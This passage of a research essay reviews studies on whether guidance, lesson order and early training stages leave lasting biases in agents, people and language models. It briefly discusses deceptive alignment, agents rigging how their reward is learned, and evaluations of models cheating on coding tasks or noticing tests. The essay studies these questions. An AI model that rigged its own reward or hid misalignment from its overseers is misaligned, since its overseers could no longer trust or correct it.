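The inoculation studies come closer to measuring values because they test for traits such as flattery and hostility. But if a trait disappears with one prompt and returns with another, training has mainly changed when the model expresses it. A low rate of misbehaviour under an ordinary prompt is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the tendency to misbehave.

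Hints could also leave preferences that these tests would miss. If a problem has equally reliable algebraic and geometric solutions, and the hints always suggest algebra, rewarding correct answers would not push the model back toward geometry after the hints stop. Further training could even strengthen the preference for algebra, as with two equally rewarded actions. Accuracy would be the same either way, so detecting the bias would require comparing the methods that hinted and unhinted models choose.

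## Can guidance change what the agent is trying to achieve?

An agent that spends its training copying a reliable guide may learn to copy because copying earns reward, or it may learn to copy regardless of reward. Both kinds of agent behave the same way while the guide is right, so researchers have to test them with a guide that is wrong.

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to move through a simulated three-dimensional world and visit coloured spheres in a repeating order. The order changes from task to task, and the agent is not told what it is. The agent earns 1 for the first sphere it enters and for each correct one after that, and loses 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. During training, a scripted partner walked the correct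 route, disappearing and reappearing at random. The agent earned nothing for following the partner, although a separate training signal taught it to track the partner's position.

Agents trained without a partner failed to solve even part of the task. The guided agent learned to follow its partner and to keep walking the route after the partner had gone. Walking a cycle in either direction earns the same reward, but in 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed was in the direction its partner had shown.

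In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the trained agent with a partner that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent receives its past rewards as an input, so it could have noticed the penalties. It kept following the partner anyway and did far worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually score 0 or 1. It still navigated skilfully around obstacles, so its abilities hadn't broken down generally. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. They call the first kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal.

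### A goal, a habit or misplaced trust

Shah and colleagues define an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well. The agent doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. "Follow the partner" meets this definition, but so would a habit of repeating any route the agent has just seen.

In one of Bhoopchand and colleagues' tests, the partner showed a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent kept walking the wrong route alone. An agent that only wanted to be near its partner would have had no reason to do that. The behaviour fits a simpler rule of walking whatever route the partner demonstrated. That rule worked throughout training because the partner was always nearly perfect, so the agent had little to gain from learning to distrust the partner.

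The researchers also trained an agent in a small, flat world with four spheres, without making the tasks harder as it improved. They measured its reliance on the partner as

$$\frac{F+H-2S}{2E},$$

where $E$ is the partner's score, and $F$, $H$ and $S$ are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout, for the first half only, and not at all. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets 0.75, one that also remembers the route gets about 1, and one that doesn't need the partner gets about 0. During training, the measure rose to 0.75, approached 1 and then fell back towards 0, while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to find the order by experiment and to walk it more efficiently than its partner did.

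In that world, following was a means to reward, and the agent dropped it when it found something better. The main agent never reached that stage, because its tasks kept getting harder and following kept earning reward. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the agent values following. It learned to copy routes without learning when to stop, and neither paper reports training it further with bad partners to see how quickly it would learn to stop. Bhoopchand and colleagues also couldn't tell whether it remembered a path on the ground or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the partner disappears to distinguish the two.

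Both papers recommend training with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when. Shah and colleagues tested the general idea of varied training in CoinRun, a video game where the coin normally sits at the far end of each level. Agents trained on the normal game ran to the end and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Agents trained on levels where the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth learned to collect it wherever it was. But designers have to think of the relevant variation in advance.

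### Teaching language models to overrule a bad plan

In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave language models unreliable guidance. This was a written plan for each task, which could be either useful or plausible but misleading. They first tested three recent models on four kinds of task. The misleading plan lowered the score in all 12 combinations, by 2 to 43 points. In ten of the 12, models scored lower with a plan that began well and then became misleading than with one that began well and stopped.

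They then trained two smaller Qwen models, one on competition maths and one on a simulated shopping site, giving them only misleading plans. In the supervised stage, each model learned to produce a successful solution despite the bad plan in its prompt. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it still saw bad plans and was rewarded only for the outcome.

| Task and training | No plan | Useful plan | Misleading plan |
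|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before training | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Maths, after supervised training | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Maths, after reinforcement learning as well | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| Shopping, before training | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| Shopping, after supervised training | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% |
| Shopping, after reinforcement learning as well | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% |

Supervised training reduced the drop in score caused by a misleading plan from 20.0 to 6.7 points in maths and from 9.8 to 0.6 in shopping. But it also made the models worse at using good plans. In maths, a useful plan raised scores by 13.3 points before training and lowered them by 3.3 points afterwards. Wang and colleagues point out that the training examples are consistent with both rejecting bad plans and ignoring all plans.

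Reinforcement learning restored some of the benefit of useful plans in maths, but the drop in score from misleading ones grew again to 16.7 points. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the final drop was only one problem smaller than before training. In shopping, the resistance to bad plans lasted, as did most of the indifference to good ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether the models learned a general skill of judging advice. In one test, four copies of a model worked on problems together. After supervised training, the copies corrected 11 wrong answers after hearing from the others, up from two, and changed one right answer to a wrong one, down from two. In another test, the model received a false note about past events. Its accuracy with the note rose from 10.0% to 14.4% after training, but its accuracy without any note rose from 21.1% to 28.9%. The false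 note therefore lowered accuracy by 14.5 percentage points after training, compared with 11.1 points before.

Training changed how much the models relied on the plan, but none of this requires a change in what they pursue. A model that follows a bad plan may have misjudged it, or may be doing what it thinks the user wants, and the scores would be the same either way.

### Advice as evidence and advice that creates the aim

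Guidance can change an agent's aim more directly if the agent learns its reward function from people. If the agent is already acting while it learns, its choice of whom to ask can affect what it ends up wanting. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent and adopts the aim that parent names. Success is easier for a banker, so the child can expect a reward of 10 if the aim is banking and 1 if it is medicine.

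Suppose first that the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favour. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. After any history of actions and observations $h$, the probability that the aim is $R$ can be written as

$$P(R \mid h)=\sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

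where each $\mu$ is a way the world might be. The child's actions affect what it knows about the world, but not which aim is right in that world.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor". Asking teaches the child nothing, and its choice of parent determines its aim. This process is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions change the reward function it should expect to end up with. The child asks the mother because it would get 10 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. It would still ask her if both aims deducted 1 point for doing so, because it would get 9 points rather than 1.

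A process can be influenceable without being riggable. If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the child has an even chance of either aim whichever parent it asks, so it can't shift the odds. But when the parents would disagree, the child's aim still depends on which one it asks. In that case, no fixed fact about the world can determine which aim is right, because the same world would have to make banking right if the child asked one parent and wrong if it asked the other.

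An agent can exploit even this weaker kind of influence. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The rewarded outcome is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, but the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

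Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a small grid version of the career problem, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step away and the mother two. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct aim. When both parents would always say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Its aim then stayed evenly split between the two careers, and it took the money for an apparent reward of 4.9. Measured by the correct aim, it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but earned 2.45 as measured by the correct aim.

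Their remedy is to define the aim by what the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy, which here was to go and ask the mother. The agent then gains nothing by avoiding her or asking someone else. In the grid, agents with this definition earned 0.9 in the first case and 5.0 in the second. But designers must decide in advance whose answer counts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

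The difference also matters after the advisers leave. An agent that treats advice as evidence about a settled aim can, in principle, use later evidence to correct a mistaken answer. But if advice created the aim, the agent judges all its later experience by that aim, so no experience can show it that the aim is mistaken. This is the clearest way for guidance to change a goal permanently, though it requires designers to build an agent that takes its aim from advice. An agent with a fixed task reward, like the one that followed its partner, has no mechanism for this.

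### False advice to people

A single piece of advice can steer people for a long time, even though they come to an experiment with their own goals. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, asked participants to learn by trial and error which symbol in each pair of unfamiliar symbols was more often correct. Before the task, they told participants about one symbol, "This symbol has the best chance of being correct," although it was the worse of its pair.

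Over 240 trials, the 103 participants in the analysis chose the better symbol in that pair less than half the time. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical participant chose it about 43% of the time, compared with 66% for the better symbol in an equally difficult pair without advice. Participants kept moving away from the advice throughout training, but in a final test without feedback, the odds were nearly five to one that they would prefer the falsely praised symbol to another that had been rewarded equally often.

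*The Neural Basis of Following Advice* (Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar effect with advice that was usually good. The 21 participants chose repeatedly among four decks of cards after receiving one recommendation from someone who had already done the task. They took 41.5% of their cards from the recommended deck and 21.5% from another deck with identical payoffs, and the preference lasted for the whole experiment.

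### Why advice might keep working

Advice could have this effect by setting a starting value, changing how people weigh later outcomes, or making it rewarding to follow advice. Suppose the recommended symbol pays 1 on 40% of choices, the alternative pays 1 on 60%, and a person updates their estimates with a learning rate of 0.1.

If advice only sets the starting value, as a potential function does for a Q-learning agent, the person might begin with an estimate of 1 for the recommended symbol. After $n$ choices of that symbol, the estimate averages $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.9^n$, which drops below 0.6 after 11 choices. False praise of this kind leads the person to choose the symbol and see how it performs, which corrects the estimate.

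If advice changes how people weigh outcomes, the person might learn twice as fast from the symbol's successes (0.2) and half as fast from its failures (0.05). The estimate $Q$ stops moving on average when the upward and downward corrections balance:

$$0.4 \times 0.2 \times (1-Q) = 0.6 \times 0.05 \times Q$$

This gives $Q \approx 0.73$. More experience brings the estimate closer to this wrong value, and the person goes on preferring the worse symbol.

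If following advice is itself rewarding, the person might get an extra 0.3 each time, whatever the outcome. The value of choosing the recommended symbol then settles at 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, above the better symbol's 0.6. With a bonus below 0.2, the person would eventually switch to the better symbol, but the recommended symbol's value would stay inflated. Only the starting value's effect must fade with experience, because the other two mechanisms distort all new evidence. Only the bonus changes what the person is trying to get, since weighing outcomes unevenly just makes the person misjudge the odds.

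Biele and colleagues found that a model with a bonus explained participants' choices much better than one with only a starting value, although a model with both also did well. Brain scans also supported the bonus. In two reward-related areas, the septal area and the left caudate, gains produced a larger response and losses a smaller drop when participants had followed the advice. The researchers conclude that following advice is "intrinsically rewarding". That may be too strong, because a reward-like response after following advice doesn't show that people follow advice to get that response.

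Tardiff and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their best-fitting model, people learn about the recommended symbol just as they learn about the others, but add a fixed amount to its value whenever they choose. In the long run, this model predicts the same choices as one in which following advice earns a bonus of the same size, so choices alone may not show whether people find following advice rewarding or defer to it out of habit. They tested a model with uneven weights, which fitted less well, but did not test one with a bonus.

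In *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, the healthy comparison group chose the better symbol on 69% of the first ten trials without misleading instructions and on 48% with them. Uneven weights and bonuses can affect choices only after participants have seen outcomes, so an effect this early suggests that a starting value or a habit of deferring to the instructions plays some part.

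The effect of advice may also persist without the advice directly changing how people learn. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017), participants received no advice, yet they learned more from outcomes that supported their choices than from outcomes that contradicted them. If advice determines someone's first few choices, this bias could lead them to keep making those choices.

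When people receive repeated advice, they judge the adviser as well as the options. In *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes*, Pereg, Hertz and colleagues (2024) had 153 people choose between two cards, with a computerised teacher's recommendation visible on 60% of trials. Participants chose the teacher's card 66% of the time when they could see the recommendation and 48% when they couldn't. The best explanation of their choices combined what they had learned about the cards, what they had learned about the value of the teacher's advice, and a constant tendency to follow that advice regardless of the results.

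Instructions don't always have a lasting effect. In *The Curve of Learning With and Without Instructions*, telling people which response went with which signal had no effect on their final response times. It gave them an early advantage in one experiment, but a second experiment did not reproduce it.

These results are a weak guide to what machines will do. The participants could still remember the advice, so the experimenters never really withdrew it. That makes the participants more like a language model with an instruction still in its prompt than a Q-learning agent whose advice has ended, which keeps only the advice's effect on its values. Tardiff and colleagues also paid participants $20 however well they did, so deferring to the experimenter didn't reduce their pay. And 240 trials can't show that a bias is permanent. The bias never fades in the models with a bonus or uneven weights,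 but the participants were still learning to ignore the advice when training stopped.

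## Does the order of lessons matter once all have been taught?

A teacher can guide a learner without extra reward or advice, just by choosing the order of lessons. Machine-learning researchers call this order a curriculum. The natural control is a learner that sees the same lessons in random order. If the two learners still differ after seeing everything, the order alone has left a bias.

### When earlier lessons leave no trace

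Suppose a model has one adjustable weight $w$, and its final lesson has the loss (a measure of error) $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. This loss has a single minimum at $w=1$, and training to convergence reaches it from any starting point. Earlier lessons affect how long the final lesson takes but not the final value of $w$.

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, analyzed how the order of lessons affects networks with very many weights. A student network learns to sort inputs into two classes, using labels from a fixed teacher network. In the main case, only half of the numbers in each input affect the label. The other half are zero in easy examples and random noise in hard ones, so easy examples help the student learn which numbers matter.

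If the student sees each example once and the learning settings are tuned for each order, easy-first does best, followed by random order and then hard-first. Easy-first mainly speeds up learning, and the final differences are modest. With large starting weights, hard-first can do best.

If the student instead trains on each batch of examples until it converges, the easy-first order has no benefit. The loss for each batch is convex and has a single minimum, so the student ends at the minimum for the last batch and keeps nothing from earlier ones.

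To make the order count, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the weights learned in the previous phase. In the one-weight example, the loss becomes

$$\tfrac12(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}(w-w_1)^2,$$

where $w_1$ is the weight after the earlier lesson and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is now at $w = (1+\gamma w_1)/(1+\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.5$, an earlier lesson that ended at 0 gives a final weight of 0.67, and one that ended at 4 gives a final weight of 2. More training can't close this gap while the penalty stays on, but if the penalty is removed, both weights move to 1. The penalty for leaving a reference model, common in language-model training, preserves earlier lessons in a similar way.

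With the penalty, the easy-first order clearly improved final accuracy when only a small share of the inputs mattered, but it could reduce accuracy when more than half did.

### Rules before exceptions

Most neural networks have losses with many valleys, so the convex argument doesn't apply to them. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three lesson orders in people and small networks. The 207 participants learned to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as wing shape, was enough to sort six of the bugs correctly, and the other two were exceptions.

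Every participant had 240 trials with feedback, a quarter of them with exceptions to a rule. Exceptions became more common over time for the rule-first group, became rarer for the exceptions-first group, and were spread evenly for the mixed group. In a final test without feedback, 65% of the rule-first group followed both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44% of the mixed group and 19% of the exceptions-first group. Networks trained on the participants' exact sequences showed the same ranking, with 51%, 41% and 29%.

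These differences could reflect what each learner saw last, since exceptions made up half of the final block for the rule-first group and none of it for the exceptions-first group. So the researchers gave every network another 48 trials with the same mixture. The exceptions-first networks caught up with the evenly mixed ones. The rule-first networks kept an advantage on exceptions, but it shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. One extra block isn't enough to tell whether the remaining advantage would also fade. The human participants had no such block, so recency may explain more of their results than of the networks'.

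Rubruck and colleagues argue that both kinds of learner first settle on the simple rule and stop using the other features. A network that barely responds to a feature gets only a weak training signal about it, so the network is slow to start using that feature again. Concentrating the exceptions late in training helps the network start using the feature again.

If this is right, the rule-first order should help most when a learner has already learned to ignore features. In a second experiment, learners first practised on different bugs, where the answer depended on either one feature or a combination of two. The rule-first order raised the networks' accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after one-feature practice and 1.8 points after two-feature practice. When the researchers froze the layer that represents the bugs, the benefit no longer depended on the type of practice, which supports their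 explanation. Among 1,027 people, the rule-first order raised the share who had learned the exceptions by the last training block from 42% to 79% after one-feature practice, and from 51% to 73% after two-feature practice.

### Critical periods

In animals, a critical period is a stage of early life when a sensory problem can cause permanent impairment. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, reported something similar in image-recognition networks. They trained the networks on blurred images first and then on clear ones for 160 more passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the networks made up to three times as many errors as controls trained only on clear images.

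Training a network on upside-down images or scrambled labels at the start caused no lasting harm. Starting with pure noise did less damage than starting with blurred images, perhaps because a network learns to ignore fine detail when trained on blurred images but learns nothing about images from noise.

Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could repair the damage from training on blurred images first. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect but repaired almost all of the damage by resetting the learning rate when training switched to clear images. In this setup, the learning rate falls by 3% with each pass, so after 140 passes over blurred images it is about a seventieth of its starting value.

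Pawlak also trained networks on 1,000 clear images before giving them the full set of 50,000. This is closer to a pure test of order, because the early lessons contained nothing wrong. These networks also did worse than the controls after 160 passes through the full set, but resetting the learning rate removed the gap. The bias had looked permanent because the later training steps were too small. Achille and colleagues had seen damage even with a constant learning rate, but Pawlak's results suggest that a constant rate can also be too low for recovery. Whether the bias lasts depends on the training method as well as the lessons, as it did for the networks that overfitted their early experience.

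Language models don't appear to have a critical period for learning a second language. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on equal amounts of two languages, either mixed together or one after the other. The models learned the second language at least as well when it came later, but unlike most adults who move abroad, they lost much of their first language once training on it stopped. They showed the human patterns, learning a later language less well and retaining the first, only when the researchers added a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the first language, similar to the one Saglietti and colleagues used.

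### The debate over path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, features learned early persist and shape what the model learns later. Separate training runs can then produce quite different models, a check halfway through training provides a lot of information about the finished model, and a small early intervention can have a large effect.

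If path dependence is low, similar training runs end with much the same solution, and later learning replaces early features. Early guidance therefore tends to lose its effect, and a model that looks safe halfway through training may not stay safe. Hebbar and Hubinger also describe a case where training has a few stable outcomes. In that case, the effect of a small nudge fades almost completely, but a large enough nudge permanently moves the model to a different outcome.

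In a talk that year, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gave evidence for both views and leaned slightly towards low path dependence. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited "grokking", where a network performs poorly on new arithmetic problems for a long time and then finds the exact solution, apparently regardless of what it learned before. He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that ordinary training reaches particular solutions about as often as drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data. As evidence for high path dependence, he cited reinforcement learning, where the same setup can succeed in one run and fail in another, and a study of BERT, an early language model from Google.

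In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the starting weights of a final classifier. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

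A model can do well on the standard test by answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words, so the training data did little to push it to learn the grammar. This resembles the case of two equally rewarded actions, where a small early difference can decide the outcome. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lay in separate valleys of the loss, which fits the idea of a few stable outcomes. But McCoy and colleagues varied the order and the starting weights together, so we can't tell from their results how much the order contributed.

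Later studies compared whole pretraining runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) analysed 50 runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, again varying both order and starting weights. All but two runs developed similarly and reached similar accuracy for their size. Yet models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the next-word predictions of different runs first grow more alike, then less alike. The predictions of larger models then slowly grow more alike again, and do so faster as model size increases, but those of the smaller models do not.

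Less evidence separates the effects of data order from those of starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that, in a model with 160 million parameters, the kinds of text that influence the model may vary slightly more with data order than with starting weights. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores between models with 1.3 billion parameters even when the order was fixed. Researchers therefore need several runs of each order to measure the effect of a curriculum.

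Together, these studies suggest that the path training takes has little effect on general skill but can strongly affect behaviour that the training data do not determine.

### Sorting a language model's training text

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) tested deliberate orderings of training text on models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every model saw the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. All the models went through the same broad phases of training, but the order affected how long they spent in each.

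Most grammatical skills changed little, and the largest changes included both gains and losses. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of wh-question by about 9 points on average. The smallest models gained the most, and the 410-million-parameter model did not gain at all. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points on average. Sorting by age of acquisition had no consistent effect on grammar.

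In a small model, reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its accuracy advantage, so the direction of sorting mattered. But sorting also changed when the models saw different kinds of text. The word-frequency order put more computer code early and more web pages late, so the effects may come from the sources rather than the difficulty of the language. Differences in training stability shrank in larger models, including a limited comparison at 1 billion parameters. Because the models didn't train on a common mixture afterward, the study can't show whether the gains and losses would have lasted.

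### A record of the order in which facts arrived

A model can retain information about the order of its lessons even after further training on all of them. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with made-up aliases so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. They then trained probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations, to tell which set an alias came from. The probes distinguished the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases not used to train them.

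The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together. The probes' accuracy fell to about 63%, mostly in the first few passes; guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to erase a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task.

The model itself can also use this information. A model that had learned two sets in turn was then trained to identify which set an alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time on unfamiliar test aliases. The researchers don't claim that models use this information in ordinary operation, so the trace could be permanent without affecting what a model does.

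### Why two training steps don't commute

Even two training steps can give different results in different orders. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, studies this effect in language models. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of lessons A and B at the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be their second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change as the weights move. A step on A with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta_0-\eta g_A$. At that point, the gradient of B is no longer $g_B$ but approximately $g_B-\eta H_B g_A$. A step on B therefore gives

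$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta_0-\eta g_A-\eta g_B+\eta^2H_Bg_A.$$

Swapping A and B gives the result for the other order. The first-order terms are the same in both, so they cancel when we subtract:

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B).$$

For example, take a single weight that starts at 0, with losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ for A and $\tfrac32(w+1)^2$ for B. The gradients at the start are −1 and 3, and the second derivatives are 1 and 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A moves the weight to 0.1, and a step on B then moves it to −0.23. In the other order, the weight goes to −0.3 and then to −0.17. The first result minus the second is −0.06, which matches the formula's value of $0.01 \times (3\times(-1)-1\times3)$. Halving the learning rate would cut the difference to a quarter.

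If training continues on both lessons together, each step multiplies the difference between the two copies by 0.6, and after ten steps it is below 0.0004. The effect of order fades here because the combined loss has only one valley. If later training used a loss with a ridge at −0.2 and a valley on each side, the copies would move into different valleys, and a tiny effect of order would become permanent.

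Sweeney tested the formula on four language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, using pairs of sources such as computer code and news. After one step on each source, the formula correctly identified which of two models had trained in which order in 66 of 72 cases. Sweeney separately trained a model with 4 billion parameters once in each order, then trained both versions for 16 more steps on a third source. The difference between the versions initially pointed in the predicted direction in 18 of 20 runs. In those 18, the median share of the difference that remained in that direction was 27% after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after 16. The two versions could still have differed in other directions.

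These tests used plain gradient descent. Many developers train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. With AdamW, the effect of order is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ rather than $\eta^2$, so it shrinks more slowly as $\eta$ falls.

### Skills and traces, not values

Most of these experiments measure skills, such as sorting bugs or judging grammar, or traces inside a model, rather than what the model pursues. The nearest exception is a set of gender-bias tests in *PolyPythias*, including one that measures how often a model prefers male words. Scores varied widely between runs, but van der Wal and colleagues think this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. More direct evidence would have to come from behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, which can depend on the data a model sees last in pretraining.

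## Do values set early in a language model's training survive later stages?

Each stage of a language model's training replaces most of the data from the stage before. Texts and example responses from an early stage can therefore act as guidance that ends when the next stage begins. To find out whether this guidance leaves a lasting bias, researchers have to train two models differently at first and then give both the same later training. Comparing one model before and after a later stage is easier, but if little changes, that stage may not have trained the model to change what it had learned.

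### Stances after fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions, drawn from prompts written by people in 75 countries, to track a model's stances through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's ratings by hand and agreed with 92 of them.

The researchers trained each of several Llama and Qwen base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on example responses from either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. Training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability was already close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly changed that probability (+0.01) but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

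The most common stance in each dataset matches that of the models trained on it. GPT-4o rated 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones as supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals, so much of the neutrality learned from WildChat was probably refusal to answer. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and the models learned the stances as a side effect.

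Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference optimisation, using a standard set of paired answers called UltraFeedback. PPO trains a reward model on the pairs and penalises the language model for moving away from its starting policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the probabilities of the two answers directly, measured against the starting policy. SimPO also works directly on the pairs but doesn't use the starting policy as a reference. The researchers conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". Their own figures for the change in the probability of support don't all fit that description:

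| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A rise of 0.27 is not minimal. On immigration, SimPO also lowered the neutral probability by 0.17. These figures appear to be for the small Llama model trained on WildChat. If so, SimPO undid almost half of what SFT had added. A fairer summary is that preference optimisation usually moved stances less than SFT did, though the amount depended on the topic and the method.

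Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the paired answers, which mostly differ in style and length and seldom in values. The DPO update makes the reason clear. For a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-)\big].$$

Here $m$ measures how much more the model favours the chosen answer than its starting policy did, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. If both answers support immigration, the first gradient makes support more likely and the second makes it less likely, so their effects on the stance largely cancel.

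To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others the opposing ones. With these pairs, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 or its opposition by 0.46, depending on which side it was trained to prefer. On abortion, it raised opposition by 0.90, an almost complete shift, although the paper describes DPO as shifting a model only partway towards stances that SFT left rare.

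PPO hardly changed the same model, which the researchers attributed to the penalty for departing from the starting policy. A weaker penalty did allow larger changes. But they also used a learning rate twenty times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO, so the methods were not compared on equal terms.

PPO's effect also depended on the earlier SFT. When the opposing answers were preferred, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.06 after SFT on WildChat and by 0.54 after SFT on Alpaca. A model that mostly declines to take sides seldom produces an opposing answer for PPO to reward, and policy gradients tend to amplify what a model already does, as in Geodesic's toy models. The Alpaca figure may be wrong, though. The appendix lists identical stance changes for a Llama and a Qwen model on every topic, so one set is almost certainly a copying error.

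### Gemini with and without its later training

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (June 2026) used much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own mixture of examples, and compared the results with the production versions, which had also gone through the later stages.

The two versions scored similarly on tests of how often a model chose the wrong action in an ethical dilemma, noticed that it was in a test, refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones, or cheated on a programming task. The researchers also looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, but caution that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

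One commenter offered a blunter explanation: "perhaps your post-training team is just bad at safety RL." If the later training did little to change safety behaviour, the SFT model's behaviour would survive even if it were easy to change. The experiment can't rule this out, because it varied the later training and kept the SFT the same. A test of persistence would train two copies of a model on different sets of SFT examples, then give both the full production training.

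Another commenter asked how the pretrained models scored before SFT, since without those scores nobody can tell how much SFT contributed. The origin of the SFT examples also matters, because if an earlier, fully trained model wrote some of them, SFT would pass on part of what that model had learned from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can change such behaviour when its data are chosen to do so. In a 2026 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes training a model on mostly ordinary reinforcement-learning data plus a small share that rewarded beneficial traits. It reports broad improvements in alignment, beyond the dataset that taught the traits. The two versions of Gemini are therefore probably similar more because of what the later training stages contained than because SFT firmly fixes a model's values.

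### A difference that only further training brings out

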